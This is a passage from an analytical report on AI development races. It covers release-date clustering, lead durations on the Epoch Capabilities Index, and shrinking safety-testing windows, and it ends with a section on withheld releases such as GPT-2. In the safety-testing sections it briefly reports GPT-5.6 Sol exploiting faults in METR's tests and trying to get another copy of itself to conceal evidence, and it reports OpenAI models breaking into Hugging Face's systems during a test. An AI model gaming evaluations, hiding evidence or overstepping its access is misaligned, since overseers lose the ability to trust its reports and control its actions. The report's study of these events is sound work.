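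At that rate, a 13-day window contains 0.62 releases on average. If releases are independent, the number in a given window follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events. The chance of four or more is then about 1 in 260, which looks like strong evidence of a pattern.

However, Qi noticed the November 12 to 24 bunch only after it had happened, and a similar bunch in any other month would have drawn the same attention. So the relevant chance is that of four releases falling this close together anywhere in the 687 days. Each release has about a 2% chance of coming soon enough after exactly three others to complete a bunch of four. Across 33 releases, that gives an expected 0.65 bunches, or about 0.55 after allowing for overlaps. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.55), or about 42%.

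The four releases in November 2025 also came from four different companies. The random model should account for how rarely one company releases two major models within two weeks. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about chatbots, found that the shortest gap between releases was 55 days for Anthropic, 104 for Google and 131 for xAI. OpenAI's was 46 days, excluding two models from different product lines that came out three days apart. If each company's releases are spaced like this, the chance of four different companies launching within some 13-day window falls to about 20%, which is still too high to rule out coincidence.

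The answer changes a lot with the list. The table applies the simpler test to three of them, without requiring four different companies.

| List | Average in 13 days | Four or more in a window chosen beforehand | Four or more in some window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-price study's calendar, plus xAI, 2024–2026 | 0.62 | 0.4% | About 42% |
| Segreto, 2025 | 0.85 | 1% | About 50% |
| Keenable, 2025 | 3.0 | 35% | Almost certain |

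*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, lists 338 frontier and major open-weight releases from January 2025 to October 2026. That is an average of about seven every 13 days, so four releases in 13 days would be fewer than usual.

These figures probably still understate the role of chance. Releases were becoming more frequent, so a cluster late in the period was more likely than a constant rate implies. The length of the window was also a choice. Green, in *The Governance Crisis*, describes a 25-day cluster that runs from Grok 4.1 to GPT-5.2 and leaves out GPT-5.1. Including Grok 4.1 in the calendar also inflated the cluster, because comparable minor versions from other months were left out. Without Grok 4.1, the cluster has three models, which is not unusual. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI released Grok-3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 within 11 days in February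 2025.

Even a same-day launch by two rivals can be a coincidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on February 5, 2026. But with 34 releases by six companies, including that day's, there is about a 50% chance that some pair of rivals would share a date at random, and more if companies avoid weekends. Later that year, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 came out within 17 days, according to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026). At the pace Segreto gives for early 2026, any 17-day window chosen beforehand would have had about a 17% chance of containing four or more releases.

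None of this shows that the launches were independent. The scan test is weak, and a company could have moved its date by a week without producing an improbable pattern.

### How much did the "code red" change?

Evidence about motive is better for the weeks after Gemini 3 launched, when Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Qi writes that industry sources described models being released soon after they were ready and managers overruling employees who asked for delays. Qi doesn't identify those sources or give details that would let readers check the claims.

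OpenAI's release dates help show how much the code red order could have sped up GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1, so the gap shrank by 68 days. If OpenAI had already planned GPT-5.2 for later in December, as TechRadar reported, the order can account for at most 20 of those 68 days, and the rest came from earlier plans.

The short gap wasn't unique either. By Epoch AI's dates, GPT-5.4 Pro followed GPT-5.3 Codex by 28 days in early 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro came 49 days after that. When launches are this frequent, most releases will closely follow a rival's by chance. Someone could describe GPT-5.4 as another response, for example, just because Anthropic and Google had also launched models in February 2026.

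The effect on safety also depends on what a company hurries. A developer with a finished model can announce it a few days early without changing how it trained the model. Launching a week earlier might reduce safety only slightly, unless the company would have spent that week testing.

Qi also treats the four months between OpenAI's releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a sign of growing competition. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released GPT-3.5 in November 2022, so the gap mostly reflects how long OpenAI held the trained model before releasing it.

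### Holidays, conferences and chips

Some clusters of releases have an obvious shared cause. Four Chinese developers released models between February 12 and 16, 2026, just before the Lunar New Year. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the wave to DeepSeek's example the year before and to the attention available during the holiday. It also suggests that developers choose this period because they expect their rivals to release then too. The holiday alone could produce the same cluster, since each company would want a large audience even if it had no rivals.

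Conferences have a similar effect. Amazon launched its Nova models at its annual re:Invent conference in both 2024 and 2025, and Alibaba announced Qwen 2.5 at its own conference. A rival can also time a launch to a conference. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google presented Gemini 1.5 Flash at Google I/O. Google announces the date of that event well in advance, so OpenAI could have chosen the day deliberately. This is probably the most suspicious pair of launches in the calendar, but OpenAI stood to gain mainly publicity from launching a day earlier.

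New chips are a less convincing explanation for clusters this tight. They might let several developers train larger models in the same year, but the developers receive the chips at different times and then spend months on training and testing. Shared hardware could therefore more easily explain several releases within a few months than several within two weeks. Google also trains Gemini on chips it designs itself.

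Faster development probably matters most for the long-term trend. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measured how long eight leading developers took to beat their own best benchmark scores. The typical interval ranged from 2.6 to 4.75 months, with OpenAI and Anthropic the fastest. Six developers that each improved every three months would together produce a better model about every 15 days, even if none of them watched the others. Rivalry may be one reason developers move so quickly, but its effect would then appear in budgets and research plans long before a launch date.

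As of October 2026, there seems to be no published statistical study of whether frontier developers time releases to their rivals' launches. The closest study is *Racing to Release* (2026), which examines models adapted from open-weight ones and shared on the website Hugging Face. Adapted models that came out later, or amid more competition, tended to receive fewer likes. This suggests a reward for releasing early, but it doesn't show that anyone hurried because of a rival. These projects are also much smaller than frontier models.

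The method Asaba and Lieberman used for soft drinks could work for GovAI's list, with xAI and the Chinese developers added. The main obstacle would be the small number of major launches. Suppose half of a company's releases would follow a rival's within a week by chance, and deliberate timing raised this to 65%. A researcher would need about 85 releases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. The share-price study's calendar lists nine OpenAI releases in almost two years.

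## How large are the leads among top developers, and how long do they last?

Launch dates show when companies acted, but most race models also depend on how far apart the companies were. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides the most detailed public record of these gaps.

### Points and months

For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve showing what a model of a given ability should score. It then finds the ability that best fits each model's results. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete.

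The faster the best score rises, the fewer months a given gap in points represents, so a follower can fall further behind in points even as its lag in months shrinks. Epoch AI found that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. A seven-point gap equals ten and a half months of progress at the earlier pace and less than six at the later one.

Researchers usually measure the lag in months by counting back to when the leader first had a model better than the follower's current best. On June 16, 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 152.7. The leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, had scored 161.3. The first closed model to beat 152.7 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out seven months before GLM-5.2. Epoch AI later estimated the recent pace of improvement at 14 points a year, and at that pace the 8.6-point gap also equals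 about seven months.

Estimates of how far open-source models lag depend on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's index and found a lag of only 3.4 months, because GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on that index. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 was 3.5 points ahead of GLM-5.2.

### Who has led since GPT-4?

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus up to June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two possible explanations: GPT-4 was exceptionally far ahead when it came out, and competition has become much fiercer since.

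However, Epoch counts models rather than companies, and OpenAI's new models often overtook its own older ones. By the scores and dates in Epoch's table, OpenAI held first place for all but about 45 of the 656 days from September 12, 2024, to the end of June 2026. Only Google displaced it, for about three weeks each with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

How long a company led before a rival passed it matters more for a race. The table shows this time, calculated from the same scores, for every leading model from August 2025 to March 2026.

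| Leading model | Days at the top | Days until another company scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61 | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 42 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 28 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 49 | 84 |

The median in the last column is nine weeks.

Some of these leads were tiny. GPT-5.3 Codex beat Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same day, by 0.3 points, or about a week of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro was also 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and their error ranges were almost identical (158.4 to 170.3 and 158.2 to 169.2). Epoch treats any increase as a change of leader and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

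OpenAI's long run also depended on its Pro versions, which use more computing power for each answer. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 158.6, more than two points below Claude Fable 5.

The lead then moved between companies more often. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164, according to *Jaeho Lee*, a page of that Epoch AI researcher's findings. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. If developers are racing to automate their own research, the software score may matter more.

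On November 11, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That put Anthropic eight points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, or about seven months of progress at the usual pace. Zvi, in *AI #195*, reported that by November 19 OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI, although it was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index.

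### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

American developers have made every leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

Those figures run only to about December 2025, but Epoch's method also works on its scores from mid-2026. The method treats models within one point of each other as equal. The best Chinese model by then, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153.2 at its release on May 19, 2026. The best American score had last been within a point of that on December 11, 2025, so the lag was about five months. By the end of June it had grown to six and a half months because no Chinese model had improved on Qwen3.7-Max. A lag measured on the day of a Chinese release will therefore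 be shorter than the average.

Tech Jack Solutions, a company blog, quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index as finding that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed," with models from both taking first place on benchmarks. This conflicts with Epoch's results less than it seems to, because Stanford compared percentage scores on benchmarks, and a model that is months behind may score only slightly lower on an easy test. A Chinese model can also take first place on one benchmark without leading an index that combines more than 50.

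Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones partly measures China's lag too. Yet Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at only four months for January to May 2026, partly because it used a more lenient method. Epoch repeatedly recalculated the scores from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise the estimate to six months.

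The gap averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Epoch AI had earlier found a gap of about 7 points, or three months, for 2023 to October 2025. The change is too small to show that closed models are pulling away.

The lag is longer on some tasks. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026.

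### Why might the public ranking be wrong?

The best models now score so high on some benchmarks that the results no longer distinguish them. The top score is 99% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, and 95% on its successor, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports a top score of 100% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. If ten more ECI points raised a model's score on a benchmark from 50% to 90%, the next ten would raise it to about 99% on the same curve, and the ten after that would add only about one percentage point.

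Epoch responds by adding harder tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 additions in July, seven of which feed into the ECI. In MirrorCode, another of Epoch's recent tests, models must rebuild real programs from scratch, and the best had scored 56%. But new tests also shift old scores slightly, which could reverse a lead of 0.3 points.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch cites evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively and that their models do worse on private benchmarks. The true gap may therefore be larger than the gap in ECI scores.

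Anthropic accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If a follower relies on distillation, its measured lag is the time it takes to copy the leader, which could be much shorter than the time it would need to make the same progress on its own. Such a follower would also slow down if the leader stopped releasing models.

The biggest problem with measuring leads from public rankings is probably that companies don't release everything they have. Suppose company A holds each model back for six months and company B for one. If B's public model is two months ahead of A's, then A's best unreleased model is three months ahead of B's. GPT-4 was an extreme case, absent from every public ranking for the seven months between the end of its training and its release.

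GPT-6.2 Astra is a more recent example. OpenAI can't have developed it in the days after Epoch reported Fable 5.2's record, so OpenAI must have been much closer to Anthropic than the public scores showed. Anthropic also had unreleased models. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system used one of them to prove a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing.

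OpenAI has since published one measure of its internal progress, the perplexity of its base models (models before they are trained to act as assistants). Zvi describes the figures in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If every developer published it for the same texts, outsiders could compare unreleased models, though predicting text well is only part of what makes a model capable.

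### Computing power and customers

The American lead in computing power is much larger than the lead in capability. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. New capacity is doubling every nine months. If both countries' stocks grow at that rate, China has about as much computing power as the United States had two years ago. Chinese models, however, are only about half a year behind American ones.

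Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* attributes the American lead in capability to an advantage in computing power, which it puts at around tenfold and credits partly to export controls on chips. Imitation could help explain why the lead in capability is much smaller. Rival American developers also split the country's computing power among themselves and use much of it to serve customers.

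Leads in customers don't follow the ECI closely either. In April 2026, Anthropic's best public model was within two points of OpenAI's, but Epoch's survey found far fewer people using Claude than ChatGPT. User numbers are also a poor guide to revenue. In the same series of surveys, 80% of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year, compared with 37% of Meta AI's, so Anthropic may find it easier to sell subscriptions.

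Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to hurry. Epoch AI argues that small leads in capability make a market advantage hard to keep, so companies must either keep improving their models or offer better services around them.

### What could a lead pay for?

The leading American developers overtake one another, while Chinese developers trail them by a fairly steady margin. Since GPT-4, neither group has pulled away from the other for long. A steady margin would fit a race in which followers respond to every advance, but shocks that affect all developers at once could also produce it.

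A nine-week lead is long enough for another round of outside testing or for fixing some known faults, but it is less than a third of the time OpenAI held GPT-4 before release. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. How much safety a lead allows depends on how long full safety would take, which nobody knows. If it took a year, a nine-week lead would allow a safety level of 0.17 at full enmity, and a seven-month lead would allow 0.58.

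Companies can't know in advance how long a lead will last. It took another company 103 days to pass GPT-5, but only 42 to pass GPT-5 Pro, which was released two months later. A delay might also encourage rivals to hurry, which would end the lead sooner.

Transformer argues that even a seven-month lead would give the United States time to strengthen its defenses before dangerous capabilities spread. But a single American developer can't spend those months on safety without losing its place, because its closest rivals are also American. The American developers would have to slow down together to use the country's lead for safety.

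## Does competition reduce safety work?

A nine-week lead lowers the danger only if the developer uses some of that time for precautions. Outsiders can look for signs of this in how long developers test their models, how much money, computing power and staff they devote to safety, and what they promise in writing. Some of these measures can improve while others worsen. A company might hire more testers but give them less time with each model, or publish a longer safety policy with fewer or weaker commitments.

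### Days instead of months

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to TechBriefly (2025), the newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers. They had recently been given only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought OpenAI should have been growing more cautious instead.

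The complaints also concerned what OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had promised to test its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests involve fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialized material, to see how dangerous it could become. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model.

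OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Dated records partly support the testers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do unaided, reported that it received GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini five days after the Financial Times article, and OpenAI (2025) wrote that METR's work on them had spanned 15 days. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR considered this a relatively short time and expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the models.

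Still, the six-month and 15-day figures measure different things. Six months is close to the whole period for which OpenAI held GPT-4 after training it, while 15 days is how long one outside group worked on two later models. OpenAI's own staff may have had longer, so the figures don't establish that testing time fell from six months to 15 days. But according to Windows Central, one of the newspaper's sources said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A 15-day test would miss them unless testers have since learned where to look.

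Windows Central cites a report that in 2024 OpenAI gave its safety team little time to test GPT-4o and sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests had begun. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) mentions DeepSeek among the rivals pressing OpenAI, but GPT-4o came out eight months before DeepSeek's R1 model, so R1 cannot be why OpenAI began shortening its tests.

By July 2026, the complaint had spread beyond OpenAI. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to a model, with a cap on its use. Tests were also becoming more expensive. One company wanted to build a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

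The Axios article includes no reply from developers about testing time, but OpenAI had made nearly the opposite claim on July 9. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes the company's "most extensive evaluation period yet," which included automated attacks on its safeguards. These attacks used about 700,000 hours of A100 chip time, equivalent to running 80 chips for a year or about 2,100 for two weeks. OpenAI gave no equivalent figure for earlier models.

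Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can run far more tests on its own computers while giving outsiders fewer days to test. The longer evaluation may also not have been OpenAI's idea. The company first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview after the Trump administration asked it to stagger access. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a process for future releases.

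### When shorter tests are enough

Some models don't need months of testing. In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, which it had already examined. The main evidence was the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated this at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. It then extended the trend to see whether near-future models would become dangerous. This approach saves effort, but METR explained that many of its checks relied on assurances from OpenAI.

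More frequent releases also complicate the comparison. Suppose a developer used to release one model a year after six months of testing, and now releases one a month after 15 days of testing. It still does 180 days of testing a year, but the time per model has fallen by more than 90%. If each model differs only slightly from the last, most of what testers learn carries over. But no test before release will catch a danger that takes two months to find. Small changes also compound, so ten successive improvements of 10% make a model about 2.6 times as capable.

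Automated tests have a different weakness, because newer models are better at cheating on them. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if they were discarded. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

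Testers therefore seem to have had less time for a harder job. That would mean testing has declined relative to the models' capabilities, even if OpenAI is right that it now runs more tests than ever.

Time before release may also be getting less useful as a measure of safety work. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during a safety test, before any release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, argued afterward that public release was no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, a developer could improve safety by testing earlier, and outsiders who counted only the days before release would miss the improvement.

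### The promise of 20%

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that each company will spend a smaller share of its resources on safety as more companies enter a race, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The leading developers don't regularly publish the share they spend on safety.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's job was to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to 20%. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products."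 OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share of its computing power could have shrunk, because the promise covered a fixed amount, 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, rather than a continuing share of its total. If that total doubled every nine months, the rate at which new AI capacity has been growing worldwide, the promised amount would be only about 0.5% of it four years later.

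This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI gave safety research less than it had promised, though Fortune's sources came largely from the disappointed side. It doesn't show that the company gave less than before, because the team was new. Rivalry is only one possible reason for the shortfall. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI needed chips to serve its rapidly growing number of customers, and it would have needed them even if it had no fear of losing a race to AGI.

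Figures on staff numbers are even scarcer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Some of those who left continued the same work elsewhere, including Leike, who joined Anthropic, a rival. Counts also depend on who is classed as safety staff, which may or may not include those who moved to security work in 2026.

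Counting published safety papers would not reliably show whether safety research has fallen. Google has restricted what its researchers publish since 2023, so a fall in papers could reflect secrecy rather than less research.

### Figures without a source

Some writers online claim that competition has cut the time for safety evaluations by 40% to 60%, and they attribute the figure to the research organization RAND. EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics* quotes this RAND estimate without naming the publication. The page does discuss a RAND work by title, but that work is a game-theoretic analysis of the race to AGI. There seems to be no RAND study that measured testing times across the industry.

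In a table on the same page, the first safety evaluation of a model shrinks from 12–16 weeks before ChatGPT to 4–6 weeks afterward, and outside review shrinks from 6–8 weeks to 1–2. The page cites an "existing knowledge base page" as the table's source. It then presents the RAND figure as independent confirmation, although the cuts in the table range from 68% to 87%. Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. The table gives the cut in the first safety evaluation as 68% to 70%, but the fall between the midpoints of the two ranges, from 14 weeks to five, is 64%.

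The other statistic, that developers cut safety budgets from 12% to 6% of research spending, also appears to have no original source. Outsiders could hardly have calculated it without accounts that the companies don't publish.

A third figure, this one with a source, appears in EA Crux Project, which reports that the industry spends 10,000 times as much on making AI more capable as on safety. It divides $100 billion of annual investment in AI by $10 million of public-sector funding for safety, and credits both amounts to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The ratio leaves out everything that companies and charities spend on safety. It may reflect governments' priorities, but it can't show whether competition made developers less careful.

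### Promises that depend on rivals

The effect of rivalry is easiest to see in the companies' written policies, two of which mention it. In April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards they require. OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. The reasoning is that one developer's strict safeguards protect the public less when users can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

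This argument is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. If a criminal can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal may change little. But if the danger is that an AI system escapes its developer's control, each system adds its own risk. Suppose a rival's careless system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and OpenAI lets the chance from its own system rise from 1% to 3%. If the two risks are independent, the total chance of disaster rises from 10.9% to 12.7%. That increase of 1.8 percentage points is almost as large as the 2-point increase there would be with no rival. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out such an adjustment, if the company applies it strictly.

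Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

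Anthropic has now made its willingness to pause depend on its lead, just as the leader's safety level depends on its lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Few other documents match a race model so closely. If every developer adopted this rule, only the leader could be in a position to pause, and closely matched developers never would be. Since leads among American developers have lasted about nine weeks, the rule might seldom require anyone to pause.

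Anthropic may behave no less safely under the weaker pledge, because it might not have kept the old one when it mattered. In that case, the new policy is simply more honest. But if the developers are in an assurance game, the change could make rivals less willing to slow down, because a conditional pledge gives them less reason to trust Anthropic than an unconditional one.

Companies also have a legal reason to promise less. Under a California law known as SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, and it remains unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A developer might therefore replace a firm promise with a vague one even if it had no rivals. But this can't fully explain the two clauses, which refer to competitors directly.

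### More policies and more outside testing

No frontier developer had a safety framework of this kind when ChatGPT came out, but twelve had one by 2025. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

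Low scores in a young industry are weak evidence about the effects of competition. The scores also cover only what companies wrote down, not what they did. Changes over time are more relevant, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any one company falling below the others.

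The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the broader AI Safety Index, which covers companies' wider conduct as well as their frameworks. The index has used 33 indicators in six areas. In July 2025, the institute's expert panel gave the highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic. Both assessments rely heavily on judgment, and neither can show whether a company would have been more careful without rivals.

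Outside testing has grown since 2023, though not steadily. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one report on a model evaluation in 2023, three in 2024, nine in 2025 and two in the first nine months of 2026. Three of the 2025 reports covered Chinese models that METR tested without their developers' involvement. The number fell in 2026 while companies were releasing models faster than ever, but METR had also begun a different kind of work, running two wider risk assessments that year. It now wants to examine developers' internal incidents and whether their AI agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing.

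Testers have also gained deeper access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could read the model's unedited reasoning, use a version without the usual safeguards and learn about the model's misbehavior inside OpenAI. In one incident, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such behavior and that the company had shared it. Outside testers could not have had comparable access in March 2023, because the reasoning models that this monitoring depends on did not yet exist.

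The developers still control the terms. They grant access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' good side. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts, which require testers to get its written approval before they publish results about unreleased models. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

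### Was rivalry the cause?

Total safety work has probably grown since 2022, but the time outsiders get to test each new model, which is the easiest part to measure, has shrunk at OpenAI and perhaps elsewhere. In a race model, more staff, longer reports and more automated attacks raise the safety level only if they slow the developer down or take resources away from improving capabilities. By that measure, OpenAI's safety level seems to have fallen between GPT-4 and o3. The public record is too thin to tell how Google's and Anthropic's have changed.

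The timing fits the prediction that developers take fewer precautions as leads narrow. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for almost a year, so OpenAI gave up little by testing it for six months. By 2025, a developer that held back a finished model for six months could expect the frontier to move by seven or eight points, more than most leaders' advantage. No developer would lose its place if they all tested for six months.

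That gives developers a motive to shorten tests, but the comparison covers only two periods at one company, OpenAI. Between those periods, OpenAI also gained hundreds of millions of users, automated some of its tests and began to release smaller updates. It may also have come to believe that its models were less dangerous than it had feared in 2022. The testers who blamed competition could see how short their deadlines were, but most of them probably did not help set those deadlines. Ordinary competition for customers would also have shortened the deadlines.

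A better test would compare how long testers had with each model with how close the nearest rival was at the time. METR has published 12 reports on evaluations it carried out with developers. If it also published when its access to each model began and ended, researchers could check whether the shortest tests came when leads were narrowest. They would need to allow for the size of each update, since a minor revision may get a short test whatever rivals are doing. With only 12 cases, they could detect only a large effect.

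## When one developer held back, did rivals take advantage?

Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, arguing that less careful developers would carry on. Four decisions to hold a model back, made before and after that change, show what rivals did. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, Google kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public until 2023, and Anthropic delayed its first Claude in 2022 and restricted Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026.

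A rival exploits another company's restraint only if it knows about the restraint, takes the opportunity it creates (usually by offering what the other company is withholding), and gains something it still has a year after the restraint ends. A rival can do well while another company waits without meeting these conditions.

In all four cases, the company delayed or limited a release but kept developing. Most race models describe a company slowing development, which gives rivals time to catch up in capability. When a company delays only a release, rivals can take customers and attention, but they get no extra time to catch up. They may fall slightly further behind, because they can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use.

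### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a text by predicting one word at a time. It published a small version but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the full release to November 5, almost nine months after the announcement.

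Rivals knew what OpenAI was withholding, and at first several of them held back too. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face explicitly adopted a staged release, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. AI21 Labs, a startup, released only a version of its own model that was as small as the GPT-2 version then available.

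These groups gave up little by waiting, since there was hardly a market for such models in 2019. The caution didn't extend to development, as Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 during the same months.

Later that August, two recent master's students from Brown University released a copy of the full model. Training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, according to Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues in *OpenGPT-2*. The students had never worked on language models before and reused much of the code for Grover, the Allen Institute's model. They wanted to show how easy the work was, and argued that large language models were the best tool for detecting generated text. In September, Salesforce released a slightly larger model, which *CTRL* (2019) describes as the largest publicly released language model to date.

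The students did gain lasting popularity for their reconstruction of OpenAI's training data, which still had close to 500,000 downloads a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). But they had given the dataset away, and its popularity did OpenAI no harm.

OpenAI didn't speed up when others released models of similar size. It said in November that it had kept to its plan so that later developers would have a complete example of a staged release. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the staged release worked or that the model had never been very dangerous.

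### LaMDA

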